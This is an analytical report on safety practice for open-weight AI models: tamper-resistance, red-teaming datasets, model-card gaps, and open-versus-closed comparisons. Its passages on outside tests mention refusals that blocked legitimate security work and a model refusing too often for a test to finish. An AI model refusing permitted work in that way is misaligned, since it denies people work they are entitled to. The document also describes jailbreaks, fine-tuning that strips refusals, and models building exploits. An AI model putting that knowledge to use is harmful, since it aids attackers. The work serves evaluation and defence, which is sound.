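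A later review for RAND, a non-profit research institute, covers many more models. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) examined 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. They argue that evaluation practices designed for closed models don't account for the particular risks of open ones, so they propose "proportional evaluation" approaches. Only one of the 37 families fulfilled all four approaches labelled PE1 to PE4, and most fulfilled none of them.

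"Most" of 37 means at least 19 families. The proposed approaches address what is different about open models, so some of these families' developers may still have run ordinary safety tests. But the larger sample makes it much less likely that the earlier results came from an unlucky choice of ten. The two reviews are not fully independent, because Casper is an author of both.

The reviews also end too early to include some recent progress. Both Thinking Machines and the Apertus team have since reported testing versions of their models that do not refuse requests.

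### Not done, not reported or not yet possible

Casper and colleagues give three possible explanations for their findings. Developers may not be using these safeguards, they may be using them without saying so, or good methods may not exist yet. The best explanation varies by safeguard.

Nobody reports training a model to resist tampering, and the best explanation is a lack of good methods. Such training aims to make safeguards survive later fine-tuning. Researchers measure its strength by how many fine-tuning steps, or small adjustments to the model's weights, the safeguards survive. Researchers who invent a defence often report that it withstands fine-tuning on thousands of examples or more, but when others attack the same defences, even the best fail after several hundred steps. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

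Even a much stronger defence might not deter anyone. Casper and colleagues point out that an attack lasting thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, said that selecting training data makes a model about ten times more resistant, but that current techniques withstand a couple of hundred steps at best. Choosing a defence is also hard for developers. According to *TamperBench* (2026), researchers have proposed dozens, but they test them against different attacks and score them differently.

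Outside tests are consistent with this explanation. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) reports that the university's researchers, working with FAR.AI, defeated the built-in safeguards of all 21 popular open models they tried. That result doesn't show whether a given developer tried to resist tampering and failed or never tried. The Future of Life Institute's *Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) explicitly lists "no tamper-resistant safeguards" for GLM-4.6 and the Qwen3 family. But it cites the models' Hugging Face pages, so it may reflect the same lack of documentation that Casper and colleagues found.

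Tracing copies is also technically difficult. Developers can hide a marker in a model's weights or output, but compressing, fine-tuning or merging the model can make many of these markers undetectable. Researchers can sometimes tell from the weights alone that one model descends from another. Doing this for every model on Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons with current methods.

Selecting training data is much more practical. Casper and colleagues cite a filter that needed less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model. The filter removed many harmless documents along with the dangerous ones, and a model trained on the filtered data could still answer questions about biological threats when users gave it a textbook or paper containing the answer. These limits are reasons to expect only partial protection, but they don't explain why four of the ten developers said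 nothing about data selection. Those four either didn't filter for safety or didn't report doing so.

Developers could also test now whether their models' safeguards withstand tampering, although the methods are imperfect. The result of an attack depends heavily on its settings. Most studies test only fine-tuning, but compressing a model or merging it with another can also weaken its safeguards, and no toolkit covers every kind of attack. A developer whose attack fails therefore can't conclude that the model would resist others.

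Those problems mainly affect tests of how hard a safeguard is to remove. A developer deciding whether to publish a model can assume that someone will remove the safeguard, then measure how dangerous the model is without it. This takes only one successful attack, and free toolkits such as FAR.AI's provide several. Measuring how much more dangerous the model would become with extra training in, say, virology is harder because it requires specialist data and more computing power. A developer without those resources can still do the simpler test and report the result.

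Some developers may have tested for misuse after removing safeguards without reporting it. Model cards have no agreed place for such results. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a form with boxes for whether the developer tested safety after each later round of training and compared the results with those of the original model. Another box records whether testing has confirmed that fine-tuning can bypass the safeguards. If developers used such a form, readers could at least see from an empty box that the developer had not claimed to run the test.

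Developers also have reasons to keep results private. The Apertus team withholds its detailed test criteria because they could help attackers, and a company might fear lawsuits or bad publicity if it published a worrying score. But a reassuring result is good publicity, and OpenAI and Thinking Machines both used theirs to justify releasing their models. A large company that reports nothing is therefore more likely to have run no test, or to have disliked the result, than to have withheld a reassuring one.

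Developers rarely report tampering evaluations, most likely because most don't run them. Within weeks of OpenAI publishing its method for testing gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Alibaba released comparable models without presenting similar tests, as Özcan and colleagues noted. Developers also have little commercial reason to test. Casper and colleagues say that private companies have limited incentives to work on strong safeguards for open models, partly because attackers can eventually undo any safeguard.

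This conclusion is uncertain because it rests on public documents. Researchers could check it by asking developers in confidence what they tested and why they left it out of their reports. Outside testers can provide some of the missing evidence, since they can download the models. But Casper and colleagues report that some major open developers don't consistently protect well-meaning testers from legal action, and that some create legal or technical obstacles for them.

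### How people build red-teaming tests

To test a model for misuse, many developers use red-teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts or conversations designed to draw out harmful answers. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse these datasets.

The researchers searched Hugging Face and Papers with Code, a site that links research papers to their software, and found 107 suitable people. They invited 76, starting with those whose work ranked highest on downloads, citations and similar measures of influence. Of the 22 who accepted, 12 had created datasets and 10 had reused existing ones. Fifteen were PhD students. Only three of the 16 people invited from industry accepted.

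Alvarado Garcia and colleagues chose interviewees for their work with datasets, regardless of whether they tested open or closed models. The interviews therefore show how people make tests that open developers might use, but not how often open developers run them. The study also excluded datasets about images, code and security exploits, so it provides little evidence about tests for hacking.

Twenty of the 22 interviewees treated red teaming as a search for prompts that produce harmful answers, since there are far too many possible prompts to try them all. Testers often use software to help with the search. They report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce a harmful answer. They also want the successful prompts to cover many subjects and differ from one another.

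A success rate can mislead when many of the successful prompts are nearly the same. Suppose a tester tries 100 prompts and 30 succeed, but 25 of the 30 are the same request with a few words changed. The success rate is 30%, but the tester has found at most six different weaknesses. Another tester with a success rate of 10% might have found ten. Several interviewees raised this problem, and one added that cost also matters because testers often pay for every prompt they send to a commercial model.

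The other two interviewees came from language technology research and treated red teaming as a matter of recognising bad content. They defined labels for harmful content in advance and checked the model's answers against them. This makes results easier to score, but testers can miss harms that the labels don't cover.

People reuse datasets partly because writing prompts from scratch takes more time and money, although it gives the creator full control. Using an existing dataset also lets researchers compare their results with earlier work, but it means adopting its creators' decisions about what counts as harm. AdvBench, for example, has 500 entries and defines harm as breaking a model's safety rules. HarmBench has about 2,400 test cases based on a fixed list of harms, including violence, hate and self-harm.

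Reusing a public dataset can also mislead developers about how safe their own model is. Other developers can train their models to refuse the dataset's prompts, and a model trained this way may do well on the test but still answer a similar request worded differently.

The datasets also don't reflect how people use chatbots. Nineteen of the 22 interviewees worked with single messages, and only three described tests that ran over several messages. A patient might mention that she is pregnant, ask about something else, and then ask whether she can take a common painkiller. The last question looks harmless on its own. A person trying to misuse a model can also split a dangerous request into innocent-looking parts.

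Alvarado Garcia and colleagues conclude that practitioners overlook the setting, the kind of interaction and who the user is. They also cite earlier work showing that most datasets are in English and come from institutions in wealthier countries. As a result, testers may never see problems that mainly affect groups such as migrants or teenagers.

Academic incentives may contribute to this. One interviewee was unenthusiastic about rewriting prompts because he felt such work "does not contribute much in terms of technology", and he placed more value on improving training and fine-tuning methods. His preference makes sense in machine learning research, which rewards new techniques. But someone has to find out what patients ask a clinic's chatbot, and that work is less likely to lead to a paper about a new technique.

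Datasets of this kind are even less useful for testing a model after someone has removed its refusals. They mostly measure whether the model will answer, and a modified model answers almost everything. A developer can't tell from a 95% success rate whether the answers would help anyone make a weapon. To find out, the developer needs difficult questions with known answers, practical tasks, or experts who can judge the advice. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss used all of these, but a small team may have only a public list of prompts.

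### Open models released since April 2026

Several of the strongest open models came out too late for either review. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists four Chinese models among the most capable: GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. It also cites a July estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that leading open models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking and related skills. Testing modified versions has therefore become more important since the reviews.

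Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 goes beyond anything Casper and colleagues found in the company's documents for GLM-4.5. But a developer can stage a release and run safety evaluations without removing the model's refusals. Z.ai helped write the framework by Tse and colleagues, so it should be able to say whether it tested modified versions of its own model.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* showed why testing for misuse matters when it reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. Firefox's developers had published the fixes in their code but had not yet sent the update to users. An attacker can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, then exploit it before people update. GLM-5.3 did this for six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. By the time of the report, anyone could already download the model, so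 Z.ai could no longer withdraw it.

Some models need little tampering before they can be misused. GLM-5.2, the previous version, refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks in an outside test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. When a model refuses nothing, an ordinary test already shows much of what an attacker could get from it. A tampering evaluation would still show whether extra training makes the model more capable.

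Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on its own services before releasing the weights, which it promised by 27 July 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes technical preparation with hosting companies and open-source maintainers, and leaves the details of the company's evaluations to a separate technical report. The delay could also have worked as a staged release, giving Moonshot time to watch for misuse, but the company would have seen only how people use K3 with its safeguards in place, not what they could do after removing them.

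K3's size makes the developer's own testing especially important. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, more than nine times as many as FAR.AI's toolkit can modify on a single server, so few independent researchers could afford to repeat the test. Few attackers could afford to modify the model either, but if one well-funded group did, a hosting company could make that version available to everyone else.

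These facts don't show whether Z.ai or Moonshot tested a version with its safeguards removed. A tampering evaluation of DeepSeek V4.1 or Qwen3.8 would be a change from what DeepSeek and Alibaba reported in 2025, but both may have changed their practice since then, as Z.ai did with its staged release.

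## What developers document, and why so much is left out

Developers' documents omit more than tampering evaluations. In a typical model card, the developer describes how they trained the model and how well it performs but writes little about what could go wrong. Cards for modified versions of other people's models tend to contain even less.

### Early studies of model cards

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined the 74,970 models on Hugging Face on 1 October 2022. Fewer than half (32,111) had a model card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. By September 2026 the share with a card had risen to 66.4%, according to Mojica-Hanke and colleagues.

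About three-quarters of the 32,111 model cards had a section on training. Only 17.4% had one on the model's limitations and 15.4% had one on evaluation, and both shares were falling. Among the 100 most-downloaded models, 39% had a section on limitations and 47% had one on evaluation. The researchers' software looked for sections by keyword, so it could have missed a warning in the middle of another section.

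In *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models*, published a year before their survey of downstream developers, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2024) studied what such warnings contain. They searched 2,347 model cards and project introductions from Hugging Face and GitHub for words related to ethics, discarded irrelevant results and duplicates, and read the remaining 265. More than 265 of the documents discussed ethics, but many developers had copied the same passage, and the researchers kept only one copy.

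About half of the 265 documents mentioned risks in how the model behaves. Of these, 75.3% mentioned them only briefly, 18.5% gave an example and 6.2% gave test results. Advice for people building on the model appeared in 28.3% of the documents, and only about a third of those had advice specific enough to follow. The developers of one chatbot model told others to do safety testing suited to their own applications but didn't explain how. The makers of Bark, which generates audio, gave more practical help by releasing a tool for detecting its output. In 21 Hugging Face cards, developers left template phrases such as "More information needed" under the headings about ethics.

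### More recent reviews

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) graded how well 100 Hugging Face model cards covered 11 subjects, rating each subject as detailed, superficial or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's design, performance scores and computing needs. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation and about 60% mentioned bias, often superficially. These shares are much higher than those Liang and colleagues found, but the two teams chose their samples and defined their categories differently, so the difference doesn't show that documentation has improved.

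Even when developers include safety information, readers may struggle to find it. The 100 cards had 947 different section names between them, and information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of these.

Mamirov and colleagues then built a scorecard, based partly on the EU AI Act's list of what makers of high-risk AI systems must document. Many open models are not high-risk systems, so a low score doesn't mean a developer broke the law. Software searched for public documents about 50 models, both open and closed, and three language models voted on how complete the documents were. The 50 models together lost the most points on deception (148 of 200), made-up answers (124 of 200) and child safety (116 of 200).

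*MÖVE* (2026), a set of AI tests for the German public sector, also used the Act's documentation criteria. It scored 39 models on 21 questions, with an average of 26.9 out of 42. The larger Apertus model, which its developers designed with the Act in mind, came first with 38. A community fine-tune of another developer's model came last with 18.

In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a model card, and about three-quarters of the models had some information about safety. In a keyword search, 256 cards matched a category covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. But the category's keywords included any word beginning with "capabilit", so a card that praised a model's coding capabilities would also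 have matched. The number of cards that discuss these dangers is probably much lower.

Among these 500 models, those with more downloads did not have more safety keywords. The number of keywords depended much more on the developer. Meta and Google used many, while the Qwen team used few. This could be consistent with the earlier finding that popular models have better cards, because Liang and colleagues compared popular models with all the others. Developers of popular models may write more than developers of obscure ones without adding more as downloads grow.

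Chae and colleagues were also concerned about how existing models influence new ones. Developers can build on another model's weights, but they also train models on text that other models wrote, or have another model grade the answers during training. The new model may then pick up the other model's behavior, including what it refuses and what it fails to catch. The researchers say developers rarely disclose this use of other models in any standard way, although they don't give a count.

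### Interviews with 17 developers

The reviews show what is missing but don't explain why. The best evidence on the reasons comes from *Navigating Uncertainties*, which Tang, Li and colleagues presented at CHI, a human-computer interaction conference, in 2026. They interviewed 17 people who had documented generative AI models on Hugging Face, GitHub or both.

The researchers found participants through personal and professional contacts and through posts and direct messages on LinkedIn and Discord. Each participant received $60 for an interview of 30 to 65 minutes. Fourteen fine-tuned models, two built models from scratch, and one trained small models to imitate larger ones. They worked in companies, in universities or on their own, and their models had uses including storytelling, mental health and voices for games. Nine also let the researchers analyse their documents.

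Tang and colleagues conclude that the developers were uncertain about what to document, how to measure it, and who should do the work.

#### What to document

Some developers doubted that the norms of responsible AI applied to open projects, where people are used to short instructions and informal help. One developer working on image models found long model cards slow to read and preferred to learn by trying the model. The storytelling developer said people usually skipped his documentation and asked for advice on Discord, relying on "word of mouth".

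Other developers had written about ethics and got little response. One company team removed material from its training data when the owners opted out, red-teamed its model, and described both steps in the model card. A developer on the team said that people called this section good but "don't find it necessary". A university developer had never received feedback on his team's section about bias and limitations.

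Developers also doubted how much they could know about a model. One said he would choose "whichever is the easiest and most quantifiable to document". He considered toxicity and bias "way too hard" because, like sarcasm, they differ between cultures. The developer on the company team tested for bias with FairFace, an established benchmark, because it was easy to run and other teams used it. He reported nothing about made-up answers because he rarely saw companies test for them. Developers therefore left out some risks because they thought them impossible to measure, although Tang and colleagues point out that researchers have ways to measure toxicity and bias across cultures.

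Even when they had the information, developers weren't sure how much to reveal. One had used copyrighted training data and feared "legal issues" if he shared it. Another worried that publishing a dataset would help competitors. A third asked why anyone would "want to share their weaknesses".

#### How to measure it

The second uncertainty was about how to evaluate models. A developer of large models complained that "everyone tests their model on different tasks", and that some competitors reported only the more lenient of two available scores. The storytelling developer knew what he wanted to measure but could not find a good benchmark for it. He compared the stories his models wrote from the same prompt, and left standard scores off the model card because "you don't need math QA benchmarks for story writing".

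Misuse was even harder to document, because developers can't see what people do with a model after downloading it. The image-model developer called his list of possible misuses a "speculative guess" and asked his company's lawyers for help. The university developer said that people who build models "don't really know where to start" with safety evaluation. His team chatted with its model to look for faults but could not say how often it made things up, so they could put only a general warning on the card.

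#### Who should do the work

The third uncertainty came from the number of people involved in making a model. One developer felt no need to report bias because the training data was public and he thought somebody else might be checking it. Another, at a start-up, wrote in his documentation that users should "re-check" the model in their own setting. This is good advice because performance varies from one use to another, but developers can also use it as an excuse for doing no checks themselves.

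Some developers were reluctant to write anything because they feared that describing a model's proper use might make them answerable for improper use. One of them, the storytelling developer, wanted a licence that freed him from responsibility for misuse, and argued that "the documentation doesn't prevent any risk". Another developer's team pasted the same disclaimer into every card.

### How this differs from earlier findings

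Earlier studies of company teams found more ordinary obstacles: vague guidelines, tools that did not fit their working routines, and too little time and support from managers. The teams mostly knew what good documentation should contain. They usually documented models built for one task, such as detecting empathy in text, that could be tested against right and wrong answers. A general-purpose model may both write stories and answer medical questions, and people can reasonably disagree about whether an answer is biased.

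Tang and colleagues therefore argue that better support from managers is not enough. Even with an extra month, the storytelling developer might not have found a suitable benchmark.

But some of what they call uncertainty looks more like a choice. The start-up developer believed that benchmarks for bias and made-up answers existed, but said his company would "focus on efficiency" first. The man who did not want to share his model's weaknesses understood how useful they would be to readers. Developers like these need a reason to disclose more, such as customers who ask for it, rather than a better benchmark.

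Resources also mattered in these interviews, as they had in the company studies. At the company with the FairFace tests, an ethics team helped write the section on bias and risks and tried to provoke offensive answers from the model. Developers with this kind of support produced one of the most thorough cards in the study. They had given their model photographs of people and asked it to write a résumé, a dating profile and a description of a recent arrest for each person, then looked for differences by race and gender.

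The 17 developers volunteered to talk about documentation, so they probably cared about it more than most developers do. The interviews are good evidence that these reasons exist, but they can't show which is the most common.

### How information disappears as people modify a model

Documentation gets shorter as people build on one another's models. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. On average, a modified model's card was about half as long as the card of the model it came from. About 30% of modified models had cards with wording that suggested a tool had generated some of the text.

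A fine-tuner can shorten a model card without making it worse by linking to the original, but limits on use also disappeared. The researchers found that the licence changed in about 15% of 320,065 cases in which one model descended from another, mostly from a restrictive licence to a looser one. Google's Gemma licence, for example, restricts sexually explicit uses, but people who modified Gemma models and changed the licence most often chose one without that restriction. Someone who sees only the newest card may never learn that the original developer had objected to a use.

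Few people who modify models write about safety. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) collected 2,688 modified versions of four small models from Meta, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Software selected model cards with relevant keywords, and a language model then judged what each one covered. By this count, 1,067 cards described the task and 147, or 5.5% of the full set, mentioned any intention or measure related to safety. A safety note doesn't always mean the model is safer, since one of the models the researchers list as having such a note is a version whose maker had removed its refusals.

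Han and Takahashi then tested seven fine-tuned versions of Meta's smallest Llama 3.2 chat model. Six scored lower on safety than Meta's version. The largest fall, 14 percentage points, was in a model whose maker had fine-tuned it on a content-safety dataset and mentioned content safety on its model card. That model also scored 30 points lower on resisting requests for help with hacking. The one version that scored higher on safety than Meta's had no safety note on its card, so anyone choosing between those two by their cards would have picked the less safe one.

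These scores are rough. Three language models judged the answers, and in a check on some of their judgements, all three agreed only about 22% of the time. The version without refusals lost less than 2 points, which suggests that small differences mean little. A fall of 30 points is harder to dismiss, and shows that someone can make a model less safe while trying to make it safer.

### One model and three cards

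Suppose a company publishes a chat model with a careful model card. The doctor in Lisbon fine-tunes it on medical questions in Portuguese. A developer in Porto then fine-tunes her version on chat logs from a clinic, to make it sound friendlier, and copies the company's safety section onto the new card. A chain this long is realistic. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence*, 7% of downloads on Hugging Face go to models that people have modified at least twice.

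| Statement on the company's card | What it is worth on the third card | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses 95% of direct harmful requests | Unreliable, because either round of fine-tuning could have weakened its refusals | Anyone who can run the model and has the test questions |
| It tells people with urgent symptoms to get help | Unreliable, because both rounds changed how it answers patients | The doctor, or clinicians at a clinic that uses it |
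| It treats men and women alike in English | Unreliable, and never covered Portuguese | The developer in Porto, or outside researchers |
| The company removed material on weapons from the training data | Still true of the company's data, but later data could have put some back | Both fine-tuners for their own data, and specialists for what the model can do |
| The training data contains no private records | True only of the company's data | Mainly the developer in Porto, who has the chat logs |
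| A filter blocks harmful answers | False unless someone has installed the filter again | Whoever runs the model |

Statements about what the company did, such as removing material on weapons, remain true but no longer describe all of the model's training. Descriptions of the model's behavior may now be wrong. For instance, a friendlier model might reassure a patient who should call an ambulance.

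Running the same questions on all three versions would show whether the model had changed, and at which step. For this, the company would have to publish its questions and the doctor would have to keep her version online. If she deleted it, nobody else could tell whether her fine-tuning or the later round had caused a problem.

The developer in Porto should repeat the basic tests, because that developer made the last change and is the only person certain to know about it. But a developer with no medical training can't judge medical advice, so any clinic that uses the model should have a clinician test the finished chatbot. The company can't be expected to do any of this testing, since it may not know the third version exists.

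Nobody has to do these tests before patients start using the model. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the same is true of modified open models in general.

### Templates

The "safety card" that Chae and colleagues propose has boxes for tests after later rounds of training and a section on ancestry, where developers would name the model they started from and any other models that wrote training data or graded answers. They would also list known failures and anything they had not tested. The card would state that its safety claims apply only to that release and that anyone who modifies the model must update or replace them. The developer in Porto could then not copy the company's section without knowing that its claims no longer applied.

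Templates help developers who don't know what to write, which was one of the problems raised in the interviews. They help less when someone has no test results to report, as the blank sections in the cards that Gao and colleagues read in 2024 show. The proposed card also runs to several pages, and the image-model developer already found existing cards too long. Chae and colleagues recognise that too many questions can crowd out useful information.

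A fine-tuner could use a much shorter form that covers the starting model, the data added, the tests repeated since, and the parts of the original model card that still apply. If no tests were repeated, "none" would be an acceptable answer, and far more useful to a reader than a copied claim that the model is safe.

### Automated checks

Software can fill in parts of a model card with almost no work from the developer. In 2022, automatic training tools appeared to have written about 85% of the environmental impact sections that Liang and colleagues found. Such a tool can record the starting model and the training settings because it already has them. It can't report whether a model gives dangerous medical advice unless someone also sets it up to test for that.

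Checking whether a card is complete is cheap too. Mamirov and colleagues scored all 50 models for less than $3. But a developer can raise this score by writing more, without testing the model or making it safer. Chae and colleagues warn about "safetywashing", in which organisations disclose information that makes them look careful but does little for safety.

Automatic tests of the models themselves would be more valuable. Tang and colleagues suggest simple bias tests and standard red-teaming templates for developers with few resources. A hosting site could use tests like these to compare a new version with the model it came from and flag a large drop in safety. Han and Takahashi's three judges disagreed with one another, which suggests that a flag should prompt a closer look rather than automatic removal.

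### Credit for documentation

Developers who feel that nobody reads their safety sections might write more if they got recognition for it. Tang and colleagues suggest letting users thank the people who write documentation and showing documentation work on developers' profiles.

One experiment has tested whether better model cards attract users. Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, in two batches a week apart, and compared their downloads with those of similar models. Weekly downloads rose by about 2% in the first batch of 26, the same as in the comparison group, and by 29% in the second batch of 16.

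The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday hid the effect in the first batch. This explanation is not very convincing because the three weeks after the second batch also included Thanksgiving. With so few models, a handful of unusual ones could have produced the increase. The cards were also general descriptions, so even a reliable effect would not show that frank warnings attract users. A developer with a worrying test result may still expect to lose users by publishing it.

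In the experiment, writing each card took an average of only 40 minutes for someone with a background in AI research who worked at Hugging Face. Most of the work in good safety documentation is the testing, and a badge or a thank-you doesn't give developers the resources to do it.

### Agreed roles

Tang and colleagues also want hosting sites to specify who documents what. The original developer would describe where the training data came from. Fine-tuners would report performance and safety in their own field, and companies that deploy a model would keep the list of suitable and unsuitable uses up to date. Sites could also notify people who build on or use the model when someone changes the original model card.

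This would settle much of the confusion in the example. The doctor would know that she was responsible for reporting on medical safety, and the clinic could not assume that the company had covered it. But it is difficult to get people to accept the roles, particularly those who think that writing about misuse will make them liable for it. A site could require developers to answer a few questions before publishing a model, but hobbyists in a hurry may enter anything that lets them complete the form.

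Tang and colleagues have not tested any of these proposals. Agreed roles and a short form for fine-tuners look like the best place to start, because they take little effort and address the stage where most safety information is lost. They will work much better if fine-tuners also have free tests to run, so they have something to report. In the meantime, a hosting site could label safety text copied from an earlier card, so readers know it describes a different model.

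## How open developers' safety work differs from closed developers'

Open and closed developers can do much the same safety work before release, though how much they do varies widely within each group. They differ most after release, when a closed developer can still see how people use a model, block users and fix faults. Outsiders also have fewer ways to check closed developers' safety work, and those developers choose what to publish about it.

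| | Closed developers | Open developers |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Trained refusals, filters and account bans that cover every user | Trained refusals that users can remove, with filters and bans only on the developer's own service |
| Published tests | Long reports from Anthropic and OpenAI, large gaps at xAI | Detailed for gpt-oss, no safeguard tests for GLM-5.2 |
| Outside evaluation | The developer decides who gets close access | Anyone with the hardware can test the model |
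| Monitoring after release | The developer can see how people use the model | The developer sees only the use of its own service |
| Correcting mistakes | The developer can change or withdraw the model for everyone | The developer can publish a new version, but old copies still work |

### Outside tests of GLM-5.2

Several outside groups compared Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, with closed models that summer. SaferAI, a non-profit, tested it on tasks in hacking and in biology with both medical and military uses. In both fields it was only a few months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and it refused none of the tasks. According to The Next Web, Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

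SaferAI's Henry Papadatos said that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk", because risk also depends on a model's safeguards. However, because Opus 4.7 refused consistently, SaferAI, an outside tester, could not measure how much the model would help someone who got past its safeguards.

In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used the most effective of 30 published jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. The jailbreaks often made the model's answers less detailed. But it never refused when testers gave it 10 tasks that involved turning a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack.

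The wording probably explains much of the difference. GLM-5.2 tends to refuse when someone states a bad purpose, which a careful attacker won't do. Refusing every such task would also hinder people defending a system, who often need to build an attack to see whether a flaw is serious. Hugging Face's security team turned to GLM-5.2 in July because closed models had blocked its legitimate requests.

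GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models in CAISI's tests, but less often than the other Chinese ones. Those American models were all closed, and CAISI tested them with their developers' filters on. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any protections Z.ai adds to its hosted service. The results fairly represent what an attacker could get from each model. They are weaker evidence of how carefully each company trained its model, and they can't separate the effect of being Chinese from the effect of being open. Adding an American open model such as gpt-oss would help separate these two effects.

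CAISI also notes that Z.ai published no results of its own on GLM-5.2's hacking ability, refusals or resistance to hijacking. Yet the model resisted hijacking fairly well. None of 31 published attacks hijacked it when it was working as an agent, and it withstood more attempts by CAISI's automated attack software than other open models did. Z.ai therefore had at least one good result it could have reported.

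Z.ai did more for its next version, GLM-5.3. Its staged release included a two-week safety evaluation, and it published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai also opened a website for disclosing security flaws and said its models had found more than 2,400. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict access for longer than Z.ai's staged release did, by requiring organisations to register to use the models that are best at exploiting security flaws.

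Anthropic's researchers were much more critical. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. An independent repeat would be valuable because Anthropic competes with Z.ai and CAISI had found the previous version of GLM moderately resistant to published jailbreaks. Anyone with enough computing power could repeat the tests on GLM-5.3, since its weights are public.

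### How far open models trail

Weak safeguards matter less on a less capable model, so the comparison also depends on how capable open models are. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that leading open models were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months before them.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. In one, models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from those a data analyst might manage to those that need a security expert. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

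The second test used simulated computer networks. Breaking into the main one, a company network with about 20 machines, takes 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over 10 runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the leading closed models even when new.

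AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. A model may also stall because it can't keep a long plan going, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step. The simulated networks had no security staff defending them, so success in them does not mean a model could break into a well-defended company. However, unlike a determined attacker, AISI did not try to get the best possible performance from the open models.

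Safeguards barely slowed the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused, mostly when a task involved taking software apart to see how it works, but it complied after the testers repeated the request a few times. The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

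When closed models are improving quickly, an open model that is only a few months behind can be much less capable. On CAISI's version of ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in building an attack, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced two months before GLM-5.2 came out, scored 57.2%. AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would match the jump that closed models made in April.

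In September, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Fasano and colleagues wrote that the open model GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks by itself. Open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed closed ones by six to ten months. The shorter gap suggests that defenders with early access to closed models have less time to fix their systems before similar abilities become available without effective safeguards.

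### What the company indexes measure

Two indexes that compare the companies more broadly give opposite impressions of openness. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, ranging from tests for dangerous abilities to protection for whistleblowers. The experts used evidence up to 3 June, and the institute also sent each company a survey.

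| Company | Open-weight models | Overall | Risk assessment | Governance | Information sharing | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None | C+ | C+ | B | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss | C | C+ | C | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Gemma | C | C+ | C- | B- | Yes |
| Meta | Llama | D+ | D+ | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | GLM | D- | F | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | Qwen | D- | F | D- | D | No |
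| xAI | Older Grok models | F | D- | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | F | F | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | Several | F | F | F | D- | No |

The four companies best known for closed models (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI) average 1.90 on the index's scale, where a C is worth 2 points and a D is worth 1. The other five average 0.77. But scores within the closed group range from 2.66 for Anthropic to 0.65 for xAI, a much larger gap than the one between the two averages.

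All four companies in the closed group are American or American-owned, while Meta is the only American company among the other five. Meta scored higher than the Chinese and French companies and about twice as high as xAI. That fits the idea that country matters as well as openness, but one company is too little evidence to establish it.

The five companies that answered the survey ranked in the top five. Companies with better practices may have more to report, or those that didn't answer may do work that the reviewers never learned about, in which case their grades are too low. Either way, the grades partly reflect how willing each company was to explain its practices.

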